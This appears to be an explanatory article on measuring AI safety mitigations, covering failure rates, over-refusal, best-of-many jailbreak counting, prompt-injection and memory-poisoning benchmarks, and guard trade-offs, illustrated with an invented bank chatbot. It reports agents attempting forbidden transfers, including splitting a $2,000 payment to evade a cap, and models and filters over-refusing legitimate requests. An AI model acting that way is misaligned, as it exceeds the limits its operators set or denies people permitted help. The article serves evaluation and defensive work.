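# Comparing AI safety evaluations before and after a mitigation

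## What a before-and-after safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation tests how an AI system responds when people ask it for things it should not provide, or for harmless things that resemble them. Developers send the system a prepared set of prompts, score each response, and summarize the scores as a rate. A mitigation is any change meant to make the system safer, from a new round of training to a filter on its replies. To judge whether a mitigation works, developers run the evaluation on the system without it (the baseline run) and with it (the candidate run). A lower rate of harmful responses in the candidate run is evidence that the mitigation works, but the strength of that evidence depends on the prompts and scoring used to produce the rate.

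### From one response to one number

The smallest unit of an evaluation is the test case, which is a single prompt or a whole conversation. The system responds to it, and a grader scores the response. The grader can be a person, a fixed rule or another language model. Microsoft uses a language model in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Each Foundry grader handles one kind of risk. For violence, self-harm, sexual content and hate, it gives a severity score from 0 to 7 and a short written reason. Scores of 0 and 1 count as very low severity, 2 and 3 as low, 4 and 5 as medium, and 6 and 7 as high. A response passes if its score is no higher than a threshold, which Microsoft sets at 3 by default.

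The main figure is the failure rate, which is the number of failed test cases divided by the total number of test cases. Microsoft calls this the defect rate. When testers write the prompts as attacks meant to make the system misbehave, it is usually called the attack success rate. Some developers instead report the share of responses that were safe, in which case higher is better.

Suppose a bank runs a chat assistant for its customers. A tester asks the assistant for a script for phoning pensioners while posing as the bank's fraud team. The assistant writes an opening line and suggests asking for the one-time passcode. The grader gives this response a 5, which is over the threshold, so the test case fails. If the test set has 500 harmful prompts, this response adds 0.2 percentage points to the headline failure rate, which reflects nothing else about the response.

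The failure rate doesn't show how severe each failure is. A 4 and a 7 each count as one failure, so a mitigation that turned every 7 into a 4 would leave the rate unchanged. A mitigation that lowered many borderline replies from 4 to 3 could halve the rate, even if a person reading the replies would struggle to see the difference.

The score is also a judgement, and people may disagree with it. Microsoft warns that human reviewers may not agree that a response labelled as low-severity violence is low-severity, and provides a column where they can mark a grade as right or wrong. A score can also reflect behaviour that the developer permits. In April 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published the system card (the safety report issued with a new model) for GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported a score of 0.868 for hate, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but its investigation found that the score came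 from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, which its policies permit. Comparing that score with an earlier model's would therefore not have shown whether hateful behaviour had changed.

### Where a mitigation acts

Safety training changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that shape all its responses. A system prompt leaves the weights unchanged and gives the model standing instructions along with the user's message. An input filter checks the message before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the reply before it reaches the user. Deployment settings limit what the system can do regardless of what the model writes. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* covers a coding agent that runs in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and lets users configure its network access.

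Real systems combine several of these mitigations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safety training, classifiers that monitor the model as it generates an answer and can stop an unsafe one partway, and a scan that blocks unsafe output in certain conversations in real time. Other automated systems look for unsafe patterns across many conversations. An evaluation that scores one prompt at a time would miss any benefit from these last systems, because a single prompt contains no such pattern.

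Developers also move safeguards, for example from prompting into training. OpenAI used to rely on extra prompting that urged caution to keep its coding models from overwriting a user's files. For GPT-5.6, it dropped the extra prompting and trained the models to avoid overwrites instead. Sol, the largest model in the family, scored slightly below its predecessor at avoiding overwrites and matched it on a combined measure that also required finishing the task.

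It is therefore important to know which parts of the system were switched on during a run. A model-level result is for the model alone, while a system-level result is for the model with its filters and other safeguards on. The GPT-5.6 card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both report their main tests of disallowed content at model level, to check the model's underlying behaviour. This is a sensible way to test safety training, but it cannot test an output filter, because with the filter off, the baseline and the candidate are the same system.

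Model-level and system-level results can also differ widely for the same product. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI found a statistically significant difference from the previous production model on disallowed sexual content. It said an additional system-level mitigation should keep graphic erotic material from reaching users, so the model-level score is weak evidence of what those users see.

For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested variants of one OpenAI model under different safeguards, partly on requests for help with evading screening. With the system-level classifiers disabled, an early variant rarely refused. Every variant with full production safeguards refused throughout the assessment. After SecureBio reported the weakness, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. A before-and-after comparison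 of the production system would not have shown this large repair, because that system was already refusing every request. The repair still seems worth knowing about, because anyone who got past the classifiers on the early variant would have had access to a model that mostly complied.

### Two ways to fail

A system can fail by helping with a request it should have refused (harmful compliance) or by refusing a harmless one (over-refusal). To catch over-refusal, testers need a separate set of prompts that sound sensitive but deserve an answer, such as a question from a customer who wants to know how card skimming works so that she can avoid it.

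If an evaluation leaves out harmless requests, a model that refuses everything gets the highest score, as Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) points out in introducing a safety ranking of AI models. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, therefore tests each one on harmful and harmless requests of the same type. It combines the two results in a weighted average that gives more weight to refusing the harmful requests. This is reasonable for a ranking but less helpful for judging a mitigation, because a gain on one set of requests can cancel a loss on the other, and how much loss a gain cancels depends on the judgment of the people who chose the weights.

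Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports harmful responses to harmful prompts separately from refusals of harmless ones. The harmful prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt, 96.34% of the model's responses to them did not assist the harm. On claude.ai, the consumer product, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, the figure was 98.54%. Harmful responses therefore fell from 3.66% to 1.46%, a drop of about 60%. On harmless prompts from the same areas, refusals rose from 0.09% to 0.47%, which is about five times as many, though still fewer than one in 200.

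The two configurations differed in more than the system prompt. The figures without the system prompt average over runs with the model's "thinking" (reasoning it writes out before answering) switched on and runs with it switched off, while claude.ai offers this model only with thinking on, so some of the change could come from that difference. Both sets of figures leave out the real-time monitoring that Anthropic applies in production, so even the claude.ai figures are not results for the full system.

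Mitigations from Anthropic and other developers show the same tradeoff between blocking harmful requests and allowing benign ones. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests in the company's coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also over-refused more. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for its cyber classifiers and accepted that they would continue to block some benign work. Filters can also make more mistakes on some inputs than on others. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters in eight languages and cautions that detection accuracy and false positives may vary in others.

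OpenAI reports that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. The number of blocks doesn't measure how much of the increase came from blocking legitimate work. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can get in the way of benign users, and it lets people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

OpenAI plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and claims that GPT-6 Astra is a Pareto improvement over its predecessors, meaning that it improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. If that is right, safety training can avoid the trade-off. But this result, too, covers only the model and leaves out any refusals that the production classifiers add.

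### An invented example: the bank adds a filter

The developers at the invented bank decide to add an output filter. It checks each of the assistant's draft replies and, if it detects help with fraud or a similar harm, sends the customer a stock message instead. Because the assistant's weights and instructions stay the same, the developers need a system-level comparison, with the filter off in the baseline run and on in the candidate run.

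The developers give both versions the same 1,000 prompts. Half are harmful, and half are harmless but sensitive, like the question about card skimming. The grader scores each response to a harmful prompt for severity from 0 to 7, and 4 or more is a failure. For harmless prompts, the grader only records whether the customer got an answer, and a stock message from the filter counts as a refusal.

| Invented results | Baseline run (no filter) | Candidate run (with filter) |
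|---|---|---|
| Failures on 500 harmful prompts | 60 (12%) | 40 (8%) |
| Refusals of 500 harmless prompts | 10 (2%) | 25 (5%) |

With the filter, failures on harmful prompts fell by a third, and refusals of harmless prompts rose to two and a half times their earlier level. Both results are accurate, so a team could cite the first to argue for shipping the filter or the second to argue against it. Pooling the two sets of prompts hides both changes, because bad outcomes fall only from 70 in 1,000 to 65, or from 7% to 6.5%. The pooled rate would also be 6.5% for a filter that let through five more harmful replies than this one and blocked five fewer harmless ones.

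The testers also chose to make the two halves of the test equal in size. Real customers will not send harmful and harmless requests in equal numbers. If sensitive but harmless requests were ten times as common as harmful ones, and the rates in the table held, then for every 1,000 harmful requests the filter would prevent 40 harmful responses and cause 300 extra refusals among the 10,000 harmless requests. Some banks would accept that tradeoff because a successful fraud is so expensive, but others would not. It is better for a bank to decide whether it would accept the tradeoff before seeing the results.

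The drop of 20 failures may also be due to chance. Language models often respond differently to the same prompt, so the unchanged assistant, tested twice, would probably not fail exactly 60 times in both tests. A statistical test can estimate how likely this variation alone is to produce a drop of 20. Even if the drop is real, the filter may not have caused it. Someone may have updated the assistant or the grader between the two runs, much as the thinking setting differed between Anthropic's two configurations.

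The headline figure also doesn't show whether the worst failures were fixed. The 20 failures that disappeared could all have been 4s, in which case the 40 that remain include every 7 from the baseline. Readers also can't tell from the totals whether those 40 were all among the original 60, or whether some prompts that used to pass now fail.

A customer who gets a stock message can rephrase the question and try again, or work up to it over ten minutes of ordinary conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports on a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argues that a model's refusal rate, or its replies to isolated prompts, can be a poor guide to what it does in actual use. The bank's 8% rate comes from 500 prompts that its own testers chose and tried once each, so we don't know whether the improvement would last through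 a month of real use.

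## Deciding in advance what counts as an improvement

To stop anyone building a case on whichever result suits them, the invented bank's developers can write down before the first run what would count as an improvement. The claim should name the behaviour that ought to change, the requests it covers, the level of the system under test and the way the testers will count. For the bank, it might read:

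> When we send each harmful request once to the full assistant, a smaller share of replies will score 4 or more for severity with the output filter on than with it off. The requests are ones that a customer, or someone posing as a customer, might plausibly type into our chat window.

"The full assistant" makes this a system-level claim. "Once" means nobody gets a second try. "4 or more" fixes the failure threshold, so nobody can raise it to 5 after noticing a cluster of 4s. The second sentence describes the population of requests, which is much larger than the test set. The bank cares about its 500 harmful prompts only because they stand in for requests people haven't sent yet.

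### What the rate estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that an attack success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability, so comparing two rates makes sense only if comparing the two probabilities does. They compare this to a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors want to know what these figures imply for future patients. If the researchers had followed the new-treatment group for only two years, nobody would accept the comparison, however many patients took part.

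For a test with one response per request, the underlying probability can be written as:

α = P( s(L(R), R) = 1 )

Here R is a request drawn at random from the population, L(R) is the system's response to it, and s is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. In a before-and-after comparison, only L should differ. If the population, the definition of harm or the number of responses changes too, the difference between the rates no longer measures the effect of the mitigation.

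Chouldechova and colleagues call this requirement conceptual coherence. Their second requirement, measurement validity, is that each rate must be a sound estimate of its probability. A comparison would fail this second requirement if the grader made more mistakes on one version's responses, or if the prompts were badly chosen. They examined 160 prompts labelled harmful in a large study by Chu and colleagues of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. One of these prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten others were about political activities, and they judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one, be borderline for seven and be clearly fine for two. A mitigation that made a model refuse all ten would lower its attack success rate, but part of that drop would be over-refusal.

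A definition of harm can also be more specific than a severity score. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters against universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. Its grading instructions include a rubric listing the topics a comprehensive answer would cover, and a response should cover at least a set number of them to count as materially answering the question. Raising that number would lower the jailbreaks' measured success rate without any change to the filter, so a claim of improvement needs to state the number.

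### One response or the best of 392

Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from a paper by Huang and colleagues, who compared two ways of attacking Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Huang's team reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for an older one. The team generated and graded one response per prompt for the older method, but generated 392 per prompt for its own, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392, and the attack counted as a success if the grader judged that response harmful.

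The 0.31 therefore estimates how often a single response is harmful, while the 0.89 roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 responses is. A prompt with only a 1% chance of producing a harmful response per try will produce at least one in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The newer method may still be better, but these two figures can't show that it is. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the older method produces 500 candidate prompts on the way to its final one, so a fairer test could have given it 392 tries too.

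They then tested how much the method of counting successes mattered. They sent 100 prompts to Llama 2 chat models under each of the 49 settings and drew 49 responses per prompt. When they counted single responses, the success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (a higher temperature makes responses more varied). When they counted a success if any of the 49 responses was harmful, the rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many prompts less likely to produce a harmful response, but also moved more prompts from almost no chance of producing one to a small chance. The average hardly changed, but more prompts produced at least one harmful response in 49 tries.

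A mitigation could lower the best-of-49 rate without affecting the single-response rate, or vice versa. No fixed factor converts one rate into the other.

The counts can also differ greatly. Chu and colleagues reported a single-response success rate of 0.31 for Llama 2 7B Chat on their 160 prompts without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 responses to each of the same prompts at a high temperature and counted a prompt as a success if any response was harmful. They got 0.83, though with a different grader.

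Huang's team was comparing attacks, but someone testing a mitigation could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a developer runs an automated test with one response per prompt, adds a filter, and then pays people to attack the filtered system for a week. The attackers will retry and rephrase their prompts, so the second rate could be higher than the first even if the filter is good.

Which count is better depends on who the bank is worried about. A single response is a fair model of a customer who gets a bad reply by accident. The best of many responses is more realistic for a fraudster who can keep trying, and the claim should include the number of tries. Storing and grading every response, rather than keeping one verdict per prompt, lets the bank calculate either rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously, and that correcting a comparison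 afterwards is often infeasible without very detailed logs.

None of this makes a lone successful attack worthless. It still proves that the system can fail, however many tries it took.

### Attempted and completed harm

For AI agents, which use software tools to take actions, testers also have to choose between counting the harmful actions an agent attempts and the ones it completes. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two open models in a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger sum to get round the cap. One version of the simulation blocked any tool call that broke the rules. Another recorded the violation but let the call go through.

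On requests that involved some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases in the version with the block, and completed one in 41% of cases in the version without it. The 41% is therefore not the share that got past the block.

The size of the gap is hard to explain. Yu and colleagues say that the agent received identical observations in both versions, and they set the models to respond deterministically, so one would expect most violations attempted in the first version to be completed in the second. They attribute the gap to "execution constraints or environmental enforcement". They also report 50 scenarios per condition in one place and 100 for this comparison, so inconsistent denominators could account for some of the gap.

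The 82% is informative even without the 41%. A report that counted only completed violations would make the blocked version look very safe, although the agent tried to break the rules in about four out of five cases. The same model never gave rule-breaking advice when it could only write text. Someone who saw only the completed violations would have no reason to worry about connecting the agent to a second payment tool without a block.

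The block might not catch everything the agent tries. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user asked for a $2,000 transfer. With the block on, the agent tried to send the full amount and failed. In the other version, it sent $1,000 twice, which a block that checked only the size of each transfer would have missed.

Evaluators should compare completed harm to decide whether people are safer with a mitigation. They should compare attempted harm to judge safety training, which is supposed to change what the model tries to do, and to find out how much safety depends on a guard that might fail. The invented bank should record both, counting harmful replies that reach customers as completed failures and all harmful drafts, including those the filter stops, as attempted failures. The filter doesn't affect the drafts, so if harmful drafts became much rarer in the candidate run, something else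 must have changed.

Counting how often a guard steps in is less useful than either. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on a simulated household robot. One of them, RoboGuard, did not step in during 82% of attacks, but 24% of attacks ended in harm with RoboGuard on, compared with 48% with no guard.

### A two-sided acceptance rule

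The bank needs a rule that covers both harmful compliance and over-refusal:

1. The failure rate on harmful requests must fall.
2. The refusal rate on harmless requests may not rise by more than a stated margin.

The bank sets its margin at 2 percentage points, so the filter may raise the refusal rate from its baseline of 2% to at most 4%. During testing the rate rose by 3 points, but both rates are estimates, so the bank needs a statistical test to determine how confidently it can say that the true increase exceeds the margin.

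Real mitigations vary widely on the second condition. The table gives results from Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* for Claude Opus 4.1 (2025), *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026), and the household robot tests.

| Source | Change | Harm | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 | Harmless responses to harmful prompts rose from 97.27% (±0.43) to 98.76% (±0.29) | Over-refusal went from 0.05% (±0.07) to 0.08% (±0.09) |
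| Tong and colleagues | AID-Guard added to DeepSeek V4 Flash | Unsafe effects fell from 1 in 144 attacks to 0 | Completed tasks fell from 41 of 48 to 20 |
| Tong and colleagues | AID-Guard added to Qwen3 Max | Unsafe effects fell from 7 in 144 attacks to 0 | Completed tasks fell from 42 of 48 to 25 |
| Wang and colleagues | RoboSafe added to a simulated robot | Attacks ending in harm fell from 47.74% to 5.75% | Completed tasks fell from 64.77% to 11.33% |

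Opus 4.1 would pass almost any version of the rule. Harmful responses fell from 2.73% to 1.24%, a much bigger change than the error margins. Over-refusal rose by 0.03 percentage points, less than the error margin on either figure. That is a 60% relative increase, so when the baseline rate is this low, it is better to set the allowed rise in percentage points. The comparison covers only single messages in English, and it compares two models rather than isolating the effect of a filter. Anthropic calls the refusal results comparable but doesn't say how large a rise would have counted as worse.

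AID-Guard restricts an agent to a list of approved actions. In the version tested, the agent had to match an approved action exactly and could use each approval only once. This lowered task completion by 43.8 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 35.4 points for Qwen3 Max. DeepSeek had one fewer unsafe effect in 144 attacks, which could easily be luck. Tong and colleagues describe this version as a stress test rather than a recommended default. On the same tasks, a much simpler defence called Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognize it, also left DeepSeek with no unsafe effects, and DeepSeek still completed all 41 tasks it had completed before.

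That evidence favors Spotlighting for a bank, but AID-Guard did better on a different set of attacks. Tong and colleagues also told Qwen to carry out 44 attacks, to simulate an agent already under an attacker's control. With Spotlighting, 29 succeeded, and with AID-Guard none did. When they submitted the attacks directly, without a model, AID-Guard blocked all 44 and allowed all 44 matching legitimate actions. Whether AID-Guard is worth its drawbacks therefore depends on whether the bank's claim is about ordinary use or about an agent that an attacker already controls.

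RoboSafe had the lowest rate of completed harm of any guard that Wang and colleagues tested, but it also blocked 91% of safe instructions. Someone choosing a guard by harm alone would have picked it.

Some teams will want a third condition that limits delay or running cost. With RoboSafe, the robot took more than four times as long on safe tasks, and the prototype of AID-Guard more than doubled the median time for a normal request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), which covers Anthropic's later work on its classifiers, presents them as "efficient production-grade defenses" and treats low running cost as a goal alongside protection. A bank could add a limit on response time in the same form as its limit on refusals.

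### Who sets the margin, and when

One option is to set the margin from the data. In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) aim for the lowest attack success rate among guards that keep performance on harmless tasks above a floor. The floor is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the unguarded system's performance, which allows for chance in the sample. Their own guard stayed above the floor with all three models tested and cut attack success from 27–31% to 4–9%. Several rival guards also reduced attack success but fell below the floor.

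This is much better than having no floor, and it leaves less room for argument, but the floor depends on how many harmless tasks the testers run. Suppose the unguarded system completes 90% of them. The lower end of the interval that Kachuee and colleagues use for pass-or-fail results is then about 83% with 100 tasks and about 88% with 1,000. A guarded system that completed 85% would pass the smaller test and fail the larger one, so a team could make the rule easier to satisfy by running fewer tasks.

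A fixed margin doesn't have this problem, but somebody has to choose it. A bank can't use statistics alone to decide how many honest customers it should turn away to stop one harmful reply. Kachuee and colleagues leave the application's owner to write the policies that their guard enforces, because writing them requires judgements about legitimate work and sensitive data. The same reasoning probably applies to the margin. The people who built the filter shouldn't set it alone, since they will usually want the filter to ship. The bank's fraud team sees the damage that harmful replies do, and its customer service team hears from refused customers, so the two could agree on a figure.

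Customer service staff can judge whether a margin is acceptable more easily when it is stated as a number of refusals instead of percentage points. With ten harmless requests for every harmful one, as before, a margin of 2 points allows up to 200 extra refusals of harmless requests for every 1,000 harmful requests.

The bank should also settle all this before anyone sees the results. Wang and colleagues ranked their guards by the average of five measures, covering harm, usability and speed. A version of Llama Guard that still let 20% of attacks end in harm came first, and RoboSafe came last. RoboSafe would have come first on completed harm alone. Both rankings are defensible, so someone who picked the measure after reading the table could have named either guard the winner.

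This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The bank's developers could report failures at 4 or more, at 6 or more, for fraud only, or for long conversations only, and each choice would sound reasonable. If a mitigation does nothing, and a team checks 20 unrelated measures that each have a 5% chance of showing a false improvement, the team has about a 64% chance of finding at least one false improvement.

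Teams can still learn from results they didn't plan for, as long as they test the new idea on new runs. After so many tasks failed under the strict version of AID-Guard, Tong and colleagues specified two looser versions and then ran all three again. With DeepSeek, the loosest version completed 22 of 48 tasks and the strict one completed 12. With Qwen, the figures were 26 and 17. No version allowed an unsafe effect in 864 attacks in total. Tong and colleagues don't claim to have measured how much the looser rules helped, partly because they couldn't control the randomness in the models' responses. Their caution seems right, since the strict version had completed 20 tasks with DeepSeek the first time, eight more than in the rerun.

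## Building test sets that match

The bank's acceptance rule compares two failure rates, and a failure rate depends on the prompts as well as the system. If the two versions are tested on different prompts, the overall failure rate can fall even when the system has gotten worse.

### When the mix changes

Suppose the invented bank had tried a new system prompt before it thought of adding a filter. Of its 500 harmful test cases, 400 are single-turn (the customer sends one message) and 100 are multi-turn (the request emerges over a conversation). For the second run, a colleague assembles a new set of 500 but includes only 50 multi-turn cases, because they take more work to write.

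| Invented results | First run (old system prompt) | Second run (new system prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn failures | 20 of 400 (5%) | 27 of 450 (6%) |
| Multi-turn failures | 40 of 100 (40%) | 22 of 50 (44%) |
| All failures | 60 of 500 (12%) | 49 of 500 (9.8%) |

With the new system prompt, the assistant did worse on both kinds of case. The overall failure rate still fell by 2.2 percentage points, because the second set had half as many of the hard cases. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If the second set had had the same mix as the first, the assistant would have failed 68 of 500 cases, or 13.6%, at the new rates.

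That recalculation corrects only for recorded differences. The colleague's prompts might also have been milder, and nobody would know to adjust for it. Sending both versions the same 500 cases removes unrecorded differences too.

Multi-turn cases are harder to hold constant. If the customer's messages follow a script, the third one may make no sense after the candidate's second reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes tests on mental health and self-harm in which a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes, so conversations with two versions of the model can soon diverge. Testers can still match the opening scenario, the simulated user's instructions and the maximum number of turns.

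Evaluators also need to choose carefully what they count. OpenAI scores these tests by the share of the assistant's messages that comply with its policies. One bad message gives a four-message conversation a score of 75% and a ten-message conversation a score of 90%. A mitigation that made conversations longer without preventing any bad messages would therefore raise the score. Counting the conversations that contain at least one bad message avoids this.

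### Missing results

Two runs that start from the same list of cases can end up with scores for different cases, because requests time out, graders crash, and a filter may return an error code where the evaluation script expects a reply.

Suppose the bank's script skips every row that has an error code, and the filter attaches one to each stock message. Among the harmless requests, the script would drop the 15 that the filter blocked and count only the 10 that the assistant itself refused. The refusal rate would come out at 10 of 485, or 2.1%, which is well under the bank's limit of 4%, when the true figure is 25 of 500, or 5%. Among the harmful requests, dropping the 20 replies that the filter stopped would give a failure rate of 40 in 480, or 8.3%, instead of 40 in 500, or 8%. The script would slightly understate the filter's benefit and hide almost all of the increase in refusals it causes.

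To avoid this, the bank can decide in advance how to count each kind of missing result. A block already counts as a refusal on a harmless prompt, and it should count as a pass on a harmful one. A time-out on a harmless prompt should count against the system, because it also leaves the customer without an answer. Time-outs on harmful prompts are harder to score, because nobody knows what the reply would have been. Testers can retry them under the same rule for both versions and report separately any that still don't finish. Those shouldn't count as passes, because a filter takes time to run and may make the candidate time out more often, and the long replies that hit the limit could well be the most detailed and harmful ones.

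*HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 328 cases in which harmful content sits in an agent's memory, tools or files until an ordinary request triggers it. One agent, Kimi Code, gave valid results for only 202 cases, and the attack succeeded in 18 of them (8.9%). Kimi Code didn't support 85 of the other cases, and 41 gave no valid result for other reasons. *HarnessSafe* leaves all 126 out of the rate, reports the coverage (62%), and never counts a missing case as safe.

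Readers can use these counts to work out how much the gaps might matter. The rate on the cases that Kimi Code supports would be 24% (59 of 243) if all 41 had been successful attacks, and 7% if none had been. The 8.9% is also not directly comparable with the 4.0% for OpenAI's agent Codex CLI, which completed all 328 cases.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran five versions of each case on Anthropic's Claude Code. One was the full attack, and the other four each removed or undid one step. The version most like a mitigation deleted the harmful content from storage just before the agent would have used it. Only 279 cases gave a valid result in all five versions. On those, the full attack succeeded 72 times (25.8%) and the deletion version 5 times (1.8%).

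The full attack succeeded in 81 of all 328 cases, or 24.7%. Zhang and colleagues warn against using this result as the "before" figure because it covers a different set of cases. In this experiment, the mistake would hardly matter, reducing the measured drop from 24.0 to 22.9 percentage points. At the bank, the same 1.1-point error would be more than a quarter of the 4-point drop in harmful replies.

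Keeping only the shared cases can also leave few cases in some parts of a test. When Zhang and colleagues compared six models in Claude Code, only 281 cases had a valid result for every model. One group shrank from 30 cases to 10 and another from 6 to 2. Their overall score gives each group its original weight, so the mix can't shift as it did with the bank's system prompt. But 10 cases now carry the weight of 30, and readers can't know that unless they see the counts.

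### Checking that harmful prompts are harmful

For its harmful prompts to match its claim, the bank should draw them from what its fraud team has seen and from red-teaming, in which people try to make the system misbehave. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra describes a similar mix of challenging requests from real use of the company's products and from human red-teaming.

Published sets of harmful prompts save time, but evaluators have to read the prompts before using them. Chu and colleagues reported that attacks using their ten prompts on political activities succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such activities. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading because they found only one clear violation among the ten prompts.

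Without any jailbreak, models complied with 31% to 52% of the 160 prompts, and with 80% to 94% in some categories, including adult content. A very high failure rate before any attack may mean that the model is unsafe or that it was right to answer. Testers can't tell which from the rate alone, so they should read the prompts in any category where the baseline fails unusually often.

The bank could ask two members of its fraud team to read every harmful prompt alongside its policy and mark it as a clear violation, borderline or fine. Prompts that are fine can move to the harmless set. Borderline prompts are worth keeping, but their results should appear separately, because people may reasonably disagree about whether the assistant should refuse them. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to flag doubtful cases and left the final decision to human reviewers, which would save the fraud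 team some reading.

As with the acceptance rule, the bank should finish this labelling before anyone sees the replies.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

A filter that blocked every message containing the word "passcode" would stop many harmful replies, but it would also block legitimate questions about passcodes. The bank would miss this if its harmless prompts were all about opening hours. To catch it, the bank can pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one that has the same topic and much of the same vocabulary. For example, the request for a script to use on pensioners could be paired with a request for a script that branch staff can use to warn pensioners about callers posing as the fraud team.

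Twins also help to check the scoring. One of the altered attacks in *HarnessSafe* replaced the harmful content with a benign version and changed nothing else. One of the 279 cases still counted as a successful attack, which Zhang and colleagues traced to a marker used to detect violations that had appeared without any harmful content to cause it. This single false alarm suggests that few of the 72 successes recorded for the unaltered attack were false alarms.

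An assistant can also serve an honest customer badly without refusing. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on legitimate requests, it looked for excessive or judgemental caveats as well as refusals. The bank's yes-or-no grade for harmless prompts is enough for an output filter that either passes a reply or replaces it, but a new system prompt could make the assistant lecture people without refusing them.

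A test set of near-misses overstates how often a filter blocks legitimate requests. If the filter blocks an extra 3% of sensitive questions, it probably blocks far fewer than 3% of all questions, since most customers want to know their balance or replace a card. A small third set of everyday requests would show whether the filter blocks those too.

### Hard cases and ordinary use

Test sets of harmful requests have the same problem. OpenAI's main tests of disallowed content, called Production Benchmarks, use conversations that represent challenging examples from production. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and cautions that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

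Failures are much rarer in ordinary traffic. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI also ran a pilot on conversations broadly representative of recent use, and estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy even without other safeguards, or about one violation in every 2,100 outputs. At that rate, a developer who tested 500 ordinary conversations before and after a mitigation would expect an average of 0.2 violations per run, and would probably see none in either. Using hard cases is a practical way to get enough failures to compare.

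There is no reliable way to convert a rate on hard cases into a rate in use. OpenAI's test for gender bias uses more than 600 prompts chosen to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, and OpenAI divides the measured result by ten to estimate the bias expected in ordinary use. This may be a fair rough guide for one model, but a mitigation could reduce bias on the difficult prompts but not on ordinary ones. Dividing the results from before and after the mitigation by ten would then show an improvement in ordinary use that hadn't happened.

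Even the direction of a change can differ between a test set and real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in difficult simulated conversations about self-harm. In online experiments, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, and said it would investigate the difference. The simulated users may have been unlike real ones, or such conversations may be too rare to show up in an online experiment. In the second case, the regression is real and will affect a few people.

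Which kind of test deserves more attention depends on the harm. In *GPT-5.6*, a review of that model's system card, the newsletter writer thezvi says he worries more about typical performance than about adversarial prompts for most disallowed content. Someone who works hard to extract a hateful statement has done little damage if such statements are rare in practice. That seems right for hateful statements but much less so for fraud, where a criminal needs only one good script. The bank should use its hard set to judge whether the filter works against such criminals, and a representative sample to estimate how often customers will see harmful replies. It could estimate that frequency with deployment simulation, which replays real past conversations and has the new version write the last reply.

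A test set built from past failures also needs a new baseline run after the prompts are chosen, and the failures that got them chosen must not count toward it. Suppose the bank finds 100 prompts that each produce a harmful reply half the time. It tries each one once and keeps the 50 or so that failed. If it runs the unchanged assistant on those 50 again, only about 25 will fail. Comparing the two runs would show the failure rate falling from 100% to 50% without any mitigation.

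Testing on a more representative set can also help show how much of an improvement comes from how the test cases were selected. One of OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy uses conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing errors, so any new model was likely to show some improvement. But GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on those conversations, and the reduction was about the same on two sets chosen in other ways. Selection is therefore unlikely to account for most of the gain.

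### Cases used to build the mitigation

Suppose the bank's developers read the 40 harmful replies that got past the filter, add rules that catch 20 of them, and run the same test again. The failure rate falls from 8% to 4%. But the developers wrote the rules for those replies, so 4% is a poor estimate of the failure rate on new requests. Lowering the filter's threshold until the test result looks good causes the same problem, even if nobody reads the replies.

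OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking has a version of this problem in its two evaluations of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. Both evaluations were splits of the data used for training, and OpenAI says they don't represent the model's ability to generalize to new attacks. The model improved on attacks through email connectors and got slightly worse on attacks through function calls. The decline is arguably more informative, because training on similar data should have made it less likely.

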